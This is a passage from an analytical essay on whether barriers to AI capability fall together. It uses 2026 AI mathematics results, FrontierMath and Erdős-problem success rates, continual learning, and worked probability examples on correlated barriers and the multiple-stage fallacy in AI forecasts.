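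| Ability rises broadly and evenly | Steady across many kinds of work | Even, with many tasks reaching the same standard within a few years | In the middle range, rising a few points a year | Grows gradually, unless many employers wait for the same standard |
| Slow barriers keep setting the pace | Can be fast on tests | Long gaps at the end, with new barriers appearing on the list | High on well-specified tasks, low on messy work | Lags far behind test scores |
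| AI research speeds its own progress | Keeps accelerating | Gaps keep shrinking, even between unrelated barriers | Climb faster on each new test than on the one before | Rises first inside AI labs, then elsewhere after delays |

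## Whether barriers share a cause: mathematics in 2026 and the abilities that lagged

Mathematics is the best candidate so far for barriers falling in a cluster. In 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of grade-school sums, slightly below the 60% scored by a group of children aged 9 to 12, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Two years later, OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. By the end of 2025, Alberto (2026) writes, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. By late November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

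If one change in how labs train models made many mathematical problems solvable in 2026, other barriers with the same cause could also fall together. The 2026 results are much weaker evidence about other barriers if companies merely tried the problems at the same time and published the answers together.

### The results of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 were new, unlike those announced in October 2025. An OpenAI vice-president said then that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had not known about (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

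| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| March | A 2019 conjecture about hypergraphs, the first problem to fall in Epoch AI's set of open problems | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 20 May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old | Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Early version of GPT-6 Astra |
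| 8 September | Solution of the Navier-Stokes problem | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| 6 October | 372 families of results in 722 papers | The same unreleased OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with Levent Alpöge |
| 2 December | Counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem | Unreleased Anthropic model |
| 4 December | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Unreleased OpenAI model |

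The mathematician Will Brian had posed the March problem with a colleague and failed to solve it, but the problem was minor. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* rated it "moderately interesting", the lowest of four categories. In July, Epoch AI dropped it from the set because it was not notable enough.

Erdős's unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that his arrangement was about as good as possible, but the model found a better one using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

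OpenAI's model took 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. Another is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI, which other mathematicians were still working through in November.

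Of the two December results, one concerns infinite-dimensional spaces (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) and the other concerns four-dimensional spheres (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, GeekRadar, 2026).

Whether these barriers fell in a cluster depends partly on how one counts them. If every famous theorem is a barrier, hundreds fell in nine months after almost none had fallen before. But a list written in 2025 might have had a single entry for mathematics, such as "prove something that specialists care about and have failed to prove". By that count, one barrier fell in 2026, and the theorems are repeated evidence of it.

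### The climb on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's mostly private collection of original math problems with known answers. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

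| Date | Best score | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | −2.9 |
| Autumn 2025 | 13% | −1.9 |
| Early 2026 | 31% | −0.8 |
| March 2026 | 38% | −0.5 |
| June 2026 (corrected test) | 88% | 2.0 |
| September 2026 (corrected test) | 97.6% | 3.7 |

A change to the test in June may explain some of the apparent acceleration in the log-odds, which rose by 2.4 in the first eight months and by 2.5 in the next three. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If the old answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the original test.

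The correction could account for much of the leap. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March, or 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for testing. The later percentages imply that 41 problems remained after the corrections. If GPT-5.4 Pro had answered the 12 corrected problems correctly in March but been marked wrong, its true score would have been 30 out of 41, or 73%. The log-odds would then have risen by 1.0 between March and June instead of 2.5. That is the extreme case, and the true rise was probably between 1.0 and 2.5.

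Prior access to the questions is a less likely explanation. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI had never seen.

The rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months was fast, even if it was steady. It is a gain of 6.6 in log-odds, over a period in which the Epoch Capabilities Index would gain about 16 points at its usual pace of 14 points a year. A single logistic curve fitted to those figures would need a slope of about 0.41 log-odds per index point, twice as steep as ARC-AGI's. As with ARC-AGI-3, the reason could be a sharp threshold or faster improvement in mathematics than in AI capability generally.

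### Four thousand problems and one release date

Some of the results came out together only because of when companies chose to publish them. In September, OpenAI said its unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The company then released everything on 6 October, a day mathematicians now call "The Drop". Dating the results by publication would make several weeks of work look like one day's.

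OpenAI had also tried a very large number of problems. It posed about 4,000 and reported 372 families of results, so

success rate = 372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

That figure is rough. A family is a group of related papers, and if each of the 722 papers had answered a separate problem, the rate would be 18%. Some families report only partial progress on a problem, and excluding them would lower the rate.

The model solved around 9% of the problems, so the barrier in open mathematics had not fallen as a whole. Its chance of solving an open problem picked at random may be different, because OpenAI chose the 4,000. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the company did not say which ones the model failed to solve. If OpenAI favoured problems that looked promising, the rate overstates how well the model would do on mathematics in general.

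The rate might well have been higher if each problem had received as much effort as Navier-Stokes, whose solution took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing. By contrast, the average solution took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

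Earlier attempts on long lists of problems let us separate the effect of trying more from the effect of succeeding more often. Quanta Magazine describes two such runs by Google DeepMind, both on Erdős problems.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Problems posed | Solved | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | −5.2 |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | −3.6 |
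| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | −2.3 |

OpenAI solved 93 times as many problems in October as Google DeepMind had in January, because it tried 5.7 times as many and its success rate was 16 times as high. The October total was 41 times the May total, with 11 times as many problems tried and a success rate less than four times as high.

In log-odds, the success rate rose by about 1.5 in the four months to May and 1.4 in the five months to October. That looks much steadier than the list of headlines does. The comparison is crude, though, because the problem lists, models and budgets all differed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also note that the nine solutions in May belonged to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously settled only four of them.

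Mathematicians outside the companies were also trying AI more often. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

Effort and timing explain the number of results better than they explain the hardest ones. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said on 1 August that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved none of the million-dollar ones. Less than six weeks later, a different OpenAI model had solved Navier-Stokes. The company had spent little on each problem in August, so more computing power could account for some of the difference. But people had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so it cannot have been solved in 2026 merely because someone tried.

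### What older models could already do

AI models could solve some of the problems before anyone knew they could. Soon after GPT-5.4 Pro solved the March problem, Epoch AI found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 could also solve it at least some of the time. After the August announcement, people used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable in ordinary chat windows to prove one of Astra's ten results, that a kind of mathematical object called a non-sofic group exists.

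In the most striking case, the unit distance problem, OpenAI credited the disproof to an unreleased model, but the mathematician Xiao Ma soon got the same disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that Ma's only real hints were to tell the model that a disproof was known, ask for a few profound ideas, and tell it to develop one of them. Nobody knows whether even older models could have found the disproof.

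This ability stayed untapped partly because models gave up too early. When Epoch AI first tested models on its open problems, the models sometimes recognised that a problem was open and stopped trying (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*). Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who got the first solution to the March problem, had learned to persuade GPT-5.2 that a problem was easier than it was. OpenAI took a similar approach in October, with a prompt that told the model it was meant to produce a full solution even if the problem was open (thezvi, 2026).

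But the hints may have helped more than they seem to. Most mathematicians expected Erdős to be right about unit distances, so a model that is told he was wrong can skip trying to prove him right, as they had been doing. Knowing that a problem has a solution within reach is also a reason to keep working on it.

The Intrinsic Perspective argued that OpenAI should have run older models on the same problem under the same conditions. Epoch AI did something close to that in August with FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose its 68 problems from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Models could try each problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, and had to write the proof or disproof in Lean so that a computer could check it.

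GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none (Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). Astra succeeded in all ten attempts that Epoch AI made with it on those two problems, which is stronger evidence of a difference than the count of two against zero, weak by itself. If the older models had been anywhere near as reliable, at least one of them would very probably have succeeded. So Astra had gained an ability that better questions alone would not have drawn out of the older models, at least on that budget.

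Steady progress can look like a sudden cluster of solutions if people are slow to use what models can already do. Suppose one more problem comes within reach of public models each month, but nobody asks about any of them for a year. When people do ask, twelve solutions appear at once, and after that they appear at one a month again. In May, The Intrinsic Perspective asked why many more problems weren't being solved if public models were so close to solving them. By August many more were, and increasingly important ones continued to be solved until December, which is hard to explain as people working through a backlog.

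### Whether the difficulties lay close together

If AI improved steadily, it would solve many problems at about the same time if they were all about equally hard. Gowers's description of 2026 fits this idea. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, he said that AI went that year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher. If AI can pass through all of those levels in a year, it should also solve many of the problems that separate them within a year. Chess programs, by contrast, took about half a century to go from beginner to champion.

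The problems were also solved in roughly the order people would have expected. Epoch AI sorted its open problems in advance into four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". The first to be solved, in March, was at the lowest level. In August, a team of people working with AI solved a problem from the third level, about a symmetry group called M₂₃. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the set included a problem that amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in December.

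However, Epoch AI's repeated attempts on the 68 Erdős problems suggest that difficulty varies widely even within a list of hard problems. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 at least once with larger budgets and various setups.

| Problems | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The two from the benchmark run | 10 | 10 |
| Three more | 10 | 4 |
| The remaining 63 | 172 | 0 |

At a 10% chance of success per attempt on the remaining problems, Astra should have produced about 17 solutions in 172 attempts. Even at an average chance of 1.7%, the probability of no solutions would have been only about 5%. Most of those problems were therefore well out of reach for Astra in that setup, and few were on the steep part of the curve. If the slope is like ARC-AGI's and ability rises 14 points a year, the chance of success takes about 1.4 years to rise from 1.7% to 50%.

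Requiring a Lean proof makes the problems harder than they would be on paper. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that nobody had formalised. Astra may have had the right idea for some problems but run out of money before it could write the full proof in Lean.

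AI systems did much better on an easier set of research questions. The second round of the First Proof project tested four systems on ten problems whose short proofs mathematicians had found but not published. On seven of the problems, at least one system got a passing grade. The gap between seven in ten and two in 68 is far too wide for all research mathematics to have become solvable at one threshold.

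How hard a problem is for people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Adamczewski and Bloom write that even a famous problem may fall to a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed. Two papers written by people had recently brought mathematicians closer to proving that non-sofic groups exist, and a mathematician quoted in Scientific American says they show that people had not reached a stalemate. How long a problem has been open partly reflects how few people had the right combination of ideas, and AI can easily try many combinations.

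A steady rise in ability can explain the order in which AI solved problems and its success rates on long lists of them. It doesn't explain why ability in mathematics rose faster than general ability.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Training could explain the difference. Labs can automatically check a model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems, then train the model on the successful ones. Mint cites this and the precise rules of mathematics as reasons AI improved so fast at the subject.

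This is fully a shared cause, because improving this kind of training could make models better at number theory, geometry and hacking in the same month, even though an expert in one may know nothing about the others. It would not help with any ability for which labs had no good way to mark attempts.

Mathematics has other advantages that are hard to separate from having checkable answers. Its definitions leave little unsaid, most of what a solver needs is in published papers, and a model can search through many approaches without consequences if one fails. The Intrinsic Perspective suggests that being able to search may matter as much as being able to check. A lab could test this by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises on checkable problems. Comparing models already on sale is a much weaker test because they differ in many other ways.

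Some parts of mathematics lagged as well. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that up to July 2026, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and no AI had built a new theory to solve a problem. In August, Brown said that Astra was not creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. A computer can check whether a proof is right, but people have to judge, often many years later, whether a conjecture was worth posing. The Riemann proof may change this assessment, since mathematicians are still studying it for new ideas.

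### The ability that scored zero

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe scores that don't fit the idea that all of AI's progress has a single cause. If it did, every lagging ability should improve when that cause strengthens. The scores come from *A Definition of AGI*, a paper that divides human thinking into ten abilities, following a theory from the psychology of intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would match a well-educated adult.

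GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Most of the gain came from handling images and sound, working with much more text at once, and doing mathematics. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which means continuing to learn from experience after training. A model that scored zero on this ability but was perfect at everything else would score 90%.

Khoja and Hiscott expected memory to need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. They thought ordinary research and engineering would probably fix the other weaknesses, including poor visual reasoning and a tendency to make things up.

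OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra agree with the first part of that forecast, although they come from different tests and so cannot be used to update the profile. Astra scored 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which Khoja and Hiscott named as a weakness. On one of OpenAI's own tests for made-up answers, Astra had an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of finding passages buried in texts of up to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%.

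Holding a million tokens in context is different from learning, because the model loses them when the session ends. When a job grows too long for Astra's context, OpenAI's coding tool Codex can now keep notes and search all the earlier text, whereas previous versions had only a summary. This stores text for the model to reread but does not change the model itself.

AI could advance so far in mathematics without long-term memory because mathematics hardly needs any. A model can start on a conjecture with the definitions and the published literature, and it loses nothing by having forgotten the last conjecture it worked on. An assistant is much less useful if they start every day without knowing their employer's habits.

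### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) centred an argument about AI's usefulness on this. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks and found that they did not improve. A human editor also begins with mediocre work, but notices mistakes, learns what the audience likes and gets better over six months. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them by the next one.

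Patel compared the usual remedy, improving the written instructions, to a strange way to teach the saxophone. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play without having practised. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become.

If Patel is right, poor memory may be a shared cause of several barriers that could later fall together. If AI can't do many office jobs because it doesn't learn from its mistakes, solving that one problem could bring all those jobs within reach. Patel expects the value of AI to jump once the problem is solved, partly because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does, and thought that less than a quarter of white-collar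 employment would disappear if AI stopped improving in 2025.

He expects the solution to arrive gradually. Companies have good reasons to release features early, so he predicted that they would release a broken version of continual learning long before one that works like a person's. If he is right, the jobs that depend on continual learning will probably become automatable over several years, starting with those that need only a little of it.

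Two replies to Patel disagree about the kind of problem this is. Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that training by trial and error could do much the same for AI. In his view, models lag because they are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples. These are differences of degree, and models were improving on both. He also thought the main obstacle in most useful tasks was something else, such as models being poor agents or getting confused.

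The other reply, from someone who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is that AI that programs better than any person would greatly speed up research. Continual learning might otherwise arrive in 2032, but with this speedup it would come later in the same year as the superhuman programmer.

Codex's notes address one of Patel's complaints. He had found that Anthropic's coding agent would undo an improvement they had made together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. An agent that can search the whole history might find the reason. That could be enough for software, where most of what matters is written down. Searching the history helps much less with an editor's sense of which clip will be funny, because nobody has put that into words. Judging by Codex, continual learning in late 2026 consists of better notes for later sessions.

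### How to test for a shared cause

Two barriers that fall in the same year need not have a cause in common. Nearly every ability of AI has improved since 2023, so almost any two barriers will seem to move together. To look for a shared cause, one first has to remove the effect of general ability. With the logistic curve, what is left over is

residual = actual log-odds of success − a × (ability − difficulty)

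Suppose a new model's general ability predicts 50% success, or log-odds of 0, on tests of geometry, hacking and business planning. The model scores 73%, 73% and 50%, so its residuals in log-odds are 1, 1 and 0. A single case like this could be luck. But if many models did unexpectedly well or badly on geometry and hacking together, and their residuals on business planning were unrelated, geometry and hacking would share a cause that general ability does not capture. If the residuals showed no pattern, general ability and the spacing of difficulties would be enough to explain any cluster.

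The second half of the test is whether the groups match how easily a computer can check the answers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra allows a rough first check because it compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of benchmarks. The two models scored almost the same on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, at 61.2 and 60.9, so general ability is unlikely to explain large differences between them on single benchmarks.

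| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting recent software flaws (ExploitBench, June to August) | 5.5% | 39.0% | 2.4 |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| Working out what a finished program does (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
| Health questions from professionals (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 0.1 |
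| OpenAI's own design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 0.1 |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.0 |

Performance in mathematics improved together with performance in two kinds of security work where success is fairly easy to check, while design and health advice hardly improved. We would expect this pattern if training on checkable answers were the shared cause. DeepSWE is the exception, because a computer can test code too. Several leading models score between 67% and 74% on it, so flaws in the test may be limiting all their scores, as flaws did on the old FrontierMath. Alternatively, checkable answers may help only where labs have gathered enough suitable problems.

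Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1 on the general index, ahead of Astra, but only 73.2% on Tier 4. Among models this close, general ability is evidently a poor predictor of mathematical ability.

A proper version of the test would use many models from several companies, and barriers listed and sorted by checkability before the results came in. The measure of general ability would also have to exclude the tests being studied. An index built mostly from mathematics and programming would rise whenever those did, which would hide their shared cause and make every other ability seem to lag for separate reasons.

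## How forecasters should treat the barriers that remain

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has tested AI models for years and helps choose the problems in Epoch AI's open set. Few people were better placed to forecast what AI would do in mathematics in 2026, but his forecasts were much too slow. In an interview with Epoch AI that January, he put the chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%, which is about 1.6% for the first year if spread evenly. He also expected AI working alone to solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry million-dollar prizes, in the same period. An OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

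Litt was cautious because he thought the hardest problems AI could solve were about as hard as the low or middling ones at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. When he asked models for ideas about deep open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. He had also not seen an AI make an interesting definition, ask a good question or build a theory. His example of a hard problem concerned the symmetry group M₂₃. He thought mathematicians would solve it if the US government spent a good part of its $200 million annual mathematics budget on it, but a team working with AI solved it in August.

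In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which implies a 25% chance of losing. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. The papers must be in number theory and good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and the AI must work without detailed guidance, on at most $100,000 of computing per paper. In January 2026, 25% felt a little low to Litt. In February he wrote that he now expected to lose, in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He thought he had misjudged both what existing models could do and what was coming.

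The Riemann proof does not settle that bet. Litt has said that an AI proving the hypothesis by itself should count, but Alpöge steered Claude towards the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The Navier-Stokes solution is not number theory and reportedly cost far more than $100,000.

Litt lost a second bet, made in December 2024 at even odds, that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Anyone who thinks an event is less than 50% likely should bet against it at even odds, so this loss is weak evidence of how wrong he was. The 15% probability he gave for a whole decade is stronger evidence that he expected progress to be too slow.

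### The forecast of 2035

After the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. thezvi shows that this was the date on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. Many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than that, though still well after 2026. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. In February, a small market on Manifold, where people bet play money, gave about a 25% chance of a proof by 2028 (Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*).

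In November 2025 the median Metaculus forecast was December 2059, according to figures listed with isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). By July 2026 it was in the 2040s. A good forecast should not drift in a predictable direction, because someone who expects to move the date earlier next month already has a reason to move it now. Yudkowsky made a similar point in December 2024. He told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way at once, because he said the news was going to come.

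Another forecast moved in the wrong direction. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters predict when AI alone will solve a Millennium problem and a peer-reviewed journal will publish the solution. Between January 2025 and June 2026, their median moved from December 2033 to December 2035, and the chance they gave to a date before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. Three months later, OpenAI's model solved Navier-Stokes, although its solution would still need to meet the conditions on independence and peer review.

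Forecasters did better when predicting whether any one of several problems would be solved. In January 2025, 182 of them gave a 58% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem before 2028 (Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*). A forecaster who has no idea which problem will be solved next can still see that several small chances add up. Considering many problems together did not always help, though. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave AI only a 13% chance of solving any of them before 2027.

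The Manifold market *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* covers the top level of Epoch AI's open problems, which is reserved for problems whose solutions could rank among the year's best mathematics. In April 2026, traders gave a 51% chance that AI would solve one of them by the end of 2027. December's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture may have settled the question a year early, but only if the matching problem in Epoch AI's set is in the top level.

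Claude did worse than the people. When asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later concluded that its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone was asking.

Some forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were far too early. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and Litt understands that mathematicians then expected a proof of the original to come soon. It took more than seventy years. Weil's proof had shown roughly what form a proof of the original should take, but several of its steps made no sense for ordinary whole numbers, and nobody knew how to replace them.

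The forecasts for 2026 that were too slow also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one unexpectedly good year for AI in mathematics made all of them wrong. A forecaster who counts them as a dozen separate failures, and concludes that every remaining barrier will fall early, is treating related events as independent. The same mistake can also make a forecast much too slow.

### Five barriers at even odds

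Suppose five barriers stand between AI and some goal, and each has an even chance of falling by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all five fall is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3%

If one cause controls all five barriers, they fall together or not at all, and the chance that all five fall is 50%. Most real cases are somewhere between this and full independence.

In a middle case, each of the five barriers has a score that is the sum of two numbers, one shared by all the barriers and one belonging to that barrier alone. All six numbers are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. A barrier falls if its score is above zero, so all five fall if the negative of the shared number is smaller than every barrier's own number. The negative of the shared number follows the same bell curve as the other five,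 so each of the six is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that all five barriers fall is therefore 1 in 6, or about 17%.

| Barriers that fall by 2030 | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | One cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| One | 16% | 17% | 0% |
| Two | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| Three | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| Four | 16% | 17% | 0% |
| All five | 3% | 17% | 50% |

The average number of fallen barriers is 2.5 in every column. Correlation makes both extremes more likely, so a forecaster who cites it to raise the chance that every barrier falls should also raise the chance that none does.

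The shared number can represent a technical cause, such as a better training method, or the forecaster's own ignorance. If a forecaster does not know whether AI will improve by 7 or 20 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that uncertainty affects the forecast for every barrier, so the barriers are correlated in the forecast even if they have nothing technical in common.

When one correlated barrier falls, the others become more likely to fall. In the middle case, the chance for the first barrier is 1/2. Given that it falls, the chance for the second is 2/3, then 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 for the rest. Multiplying these gives

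1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6

which is the right answer. Multiplication is therefore sound as long as each probability assumes that the earlier barriers have already fallen. The mistake is to keep using 1/2.

Traders made an update of this kind after the Riemann proof. On a real-money market, they had put the chance of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 at about 5%, and within a week they put it at more than 50%. That multiplies the odds by at least 19, which is justified only if a Riemann proof in 2026 was at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP will soon be settled as in a world where it won't. In the middle case above, the fall of one barrier only doubles the odds on the next. thezvi called the jump an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

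### Ten steps to 0.4%

The best-known multiplication of this kind in AI forecasting appears in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. They argued that ten things would have to happen for AI to become cheap and capable enough to do nearly all human work. These included inventing the algorithms, making AI learn quickly, producing far more chips and power, and avoiding disruption by events such as wars and pandemics. They gave each step a probability between 16% and 95%, and the product was 0.4%. Their standard was high enough to exclude both superhuman AI that cost too much to run and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

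Yudkowsky had already criticised such estimates, calling the error the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that people who break an event into many stages don't raise the later probabilities enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding, are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, and overlook other routes to the same result. One of his examples was an August 2015 forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver, which gave Donald Trump an even chance at each of six stages and so about a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, which Trump won. With correlations of 0.5 between the stages, six even chances give a 14% chance of passing all six.

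When a reader objected that cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production were strongly correlated, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that such factors were "massively correlated" but said they had allowed for this by using conditional probabilities. Their 46% for the expansion of chips and power assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and would have been much lower without that assumption. They also pointed out that conditioning can lower a probability, since they thought a world on the verge of such AI would face higher risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics.

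This defence answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but it cannot show that they raised the probabilities enough, and small errors compound over ten steps. Their overall estimate of roughly 0.4% implies a typical probability of about 58% per step. If the typical figure were 72%, the overall probability would be 3.7%, and at 80% it would be 11%.

A commenter on the forum where they published made a different objection, that the argument was "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it required too many things at once. The commenter thought AI would probably transform the economy well before it learned as quickly as people do, so learning speed should not be a requirement. Including an unnecessary step can greatly distort the result. Suppose a step has a 40% chance of happening, but AI has a 50% chance of reaching the goal some other way if it doesn't. Forecasters should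 then multiply by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, rather than 0.4.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% runs to 2043, so nobody can mark it wrong yet. But it is too confident for an argument that could be wrong in so many places, and they wrote that it was much lower than their own intuition. Someone who is 90% confident in the ten steps, and would otherwise have said 30%, should arrive at 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.4%, nearly all of which comes from the chance that the list is wrong.

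### Barriers missing from the list

A list of barriers can also be too short. No list of the barriers to an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have included writing the proof so that people could read it. When Alpöge asked Claude for a version in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an unreadable travesty, so he published 17 million lines of computer code instead. The code proves the hypothesis, but mathematicians also want to understand why it is true, and Alpöge does not yet follow all of the argument.

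Overlooking a barrier distorts a forecast more when that barrier is unrelated to the listed ones. Suppose the forecaster with five correlated barriers has overlooked two more, each with an even chance of falling. If they share the same cause as the rest, the chance that all seven fall is 1 in 8, not much below the 1 in 6 for the listed five. If they are unrelated to the rest and to each other, it is 1/6 × 1/4, or 1 in 24. The most damaging omissions are therefore barriers of a different kind from everything on the list, such as laws, customers' trust or access to records, which people who list technical weaknesses are likely to miss.

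Forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress when they treat barriers as independent, and overestimate it when they forget some of them. These errors have different sources, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Arguments and trends

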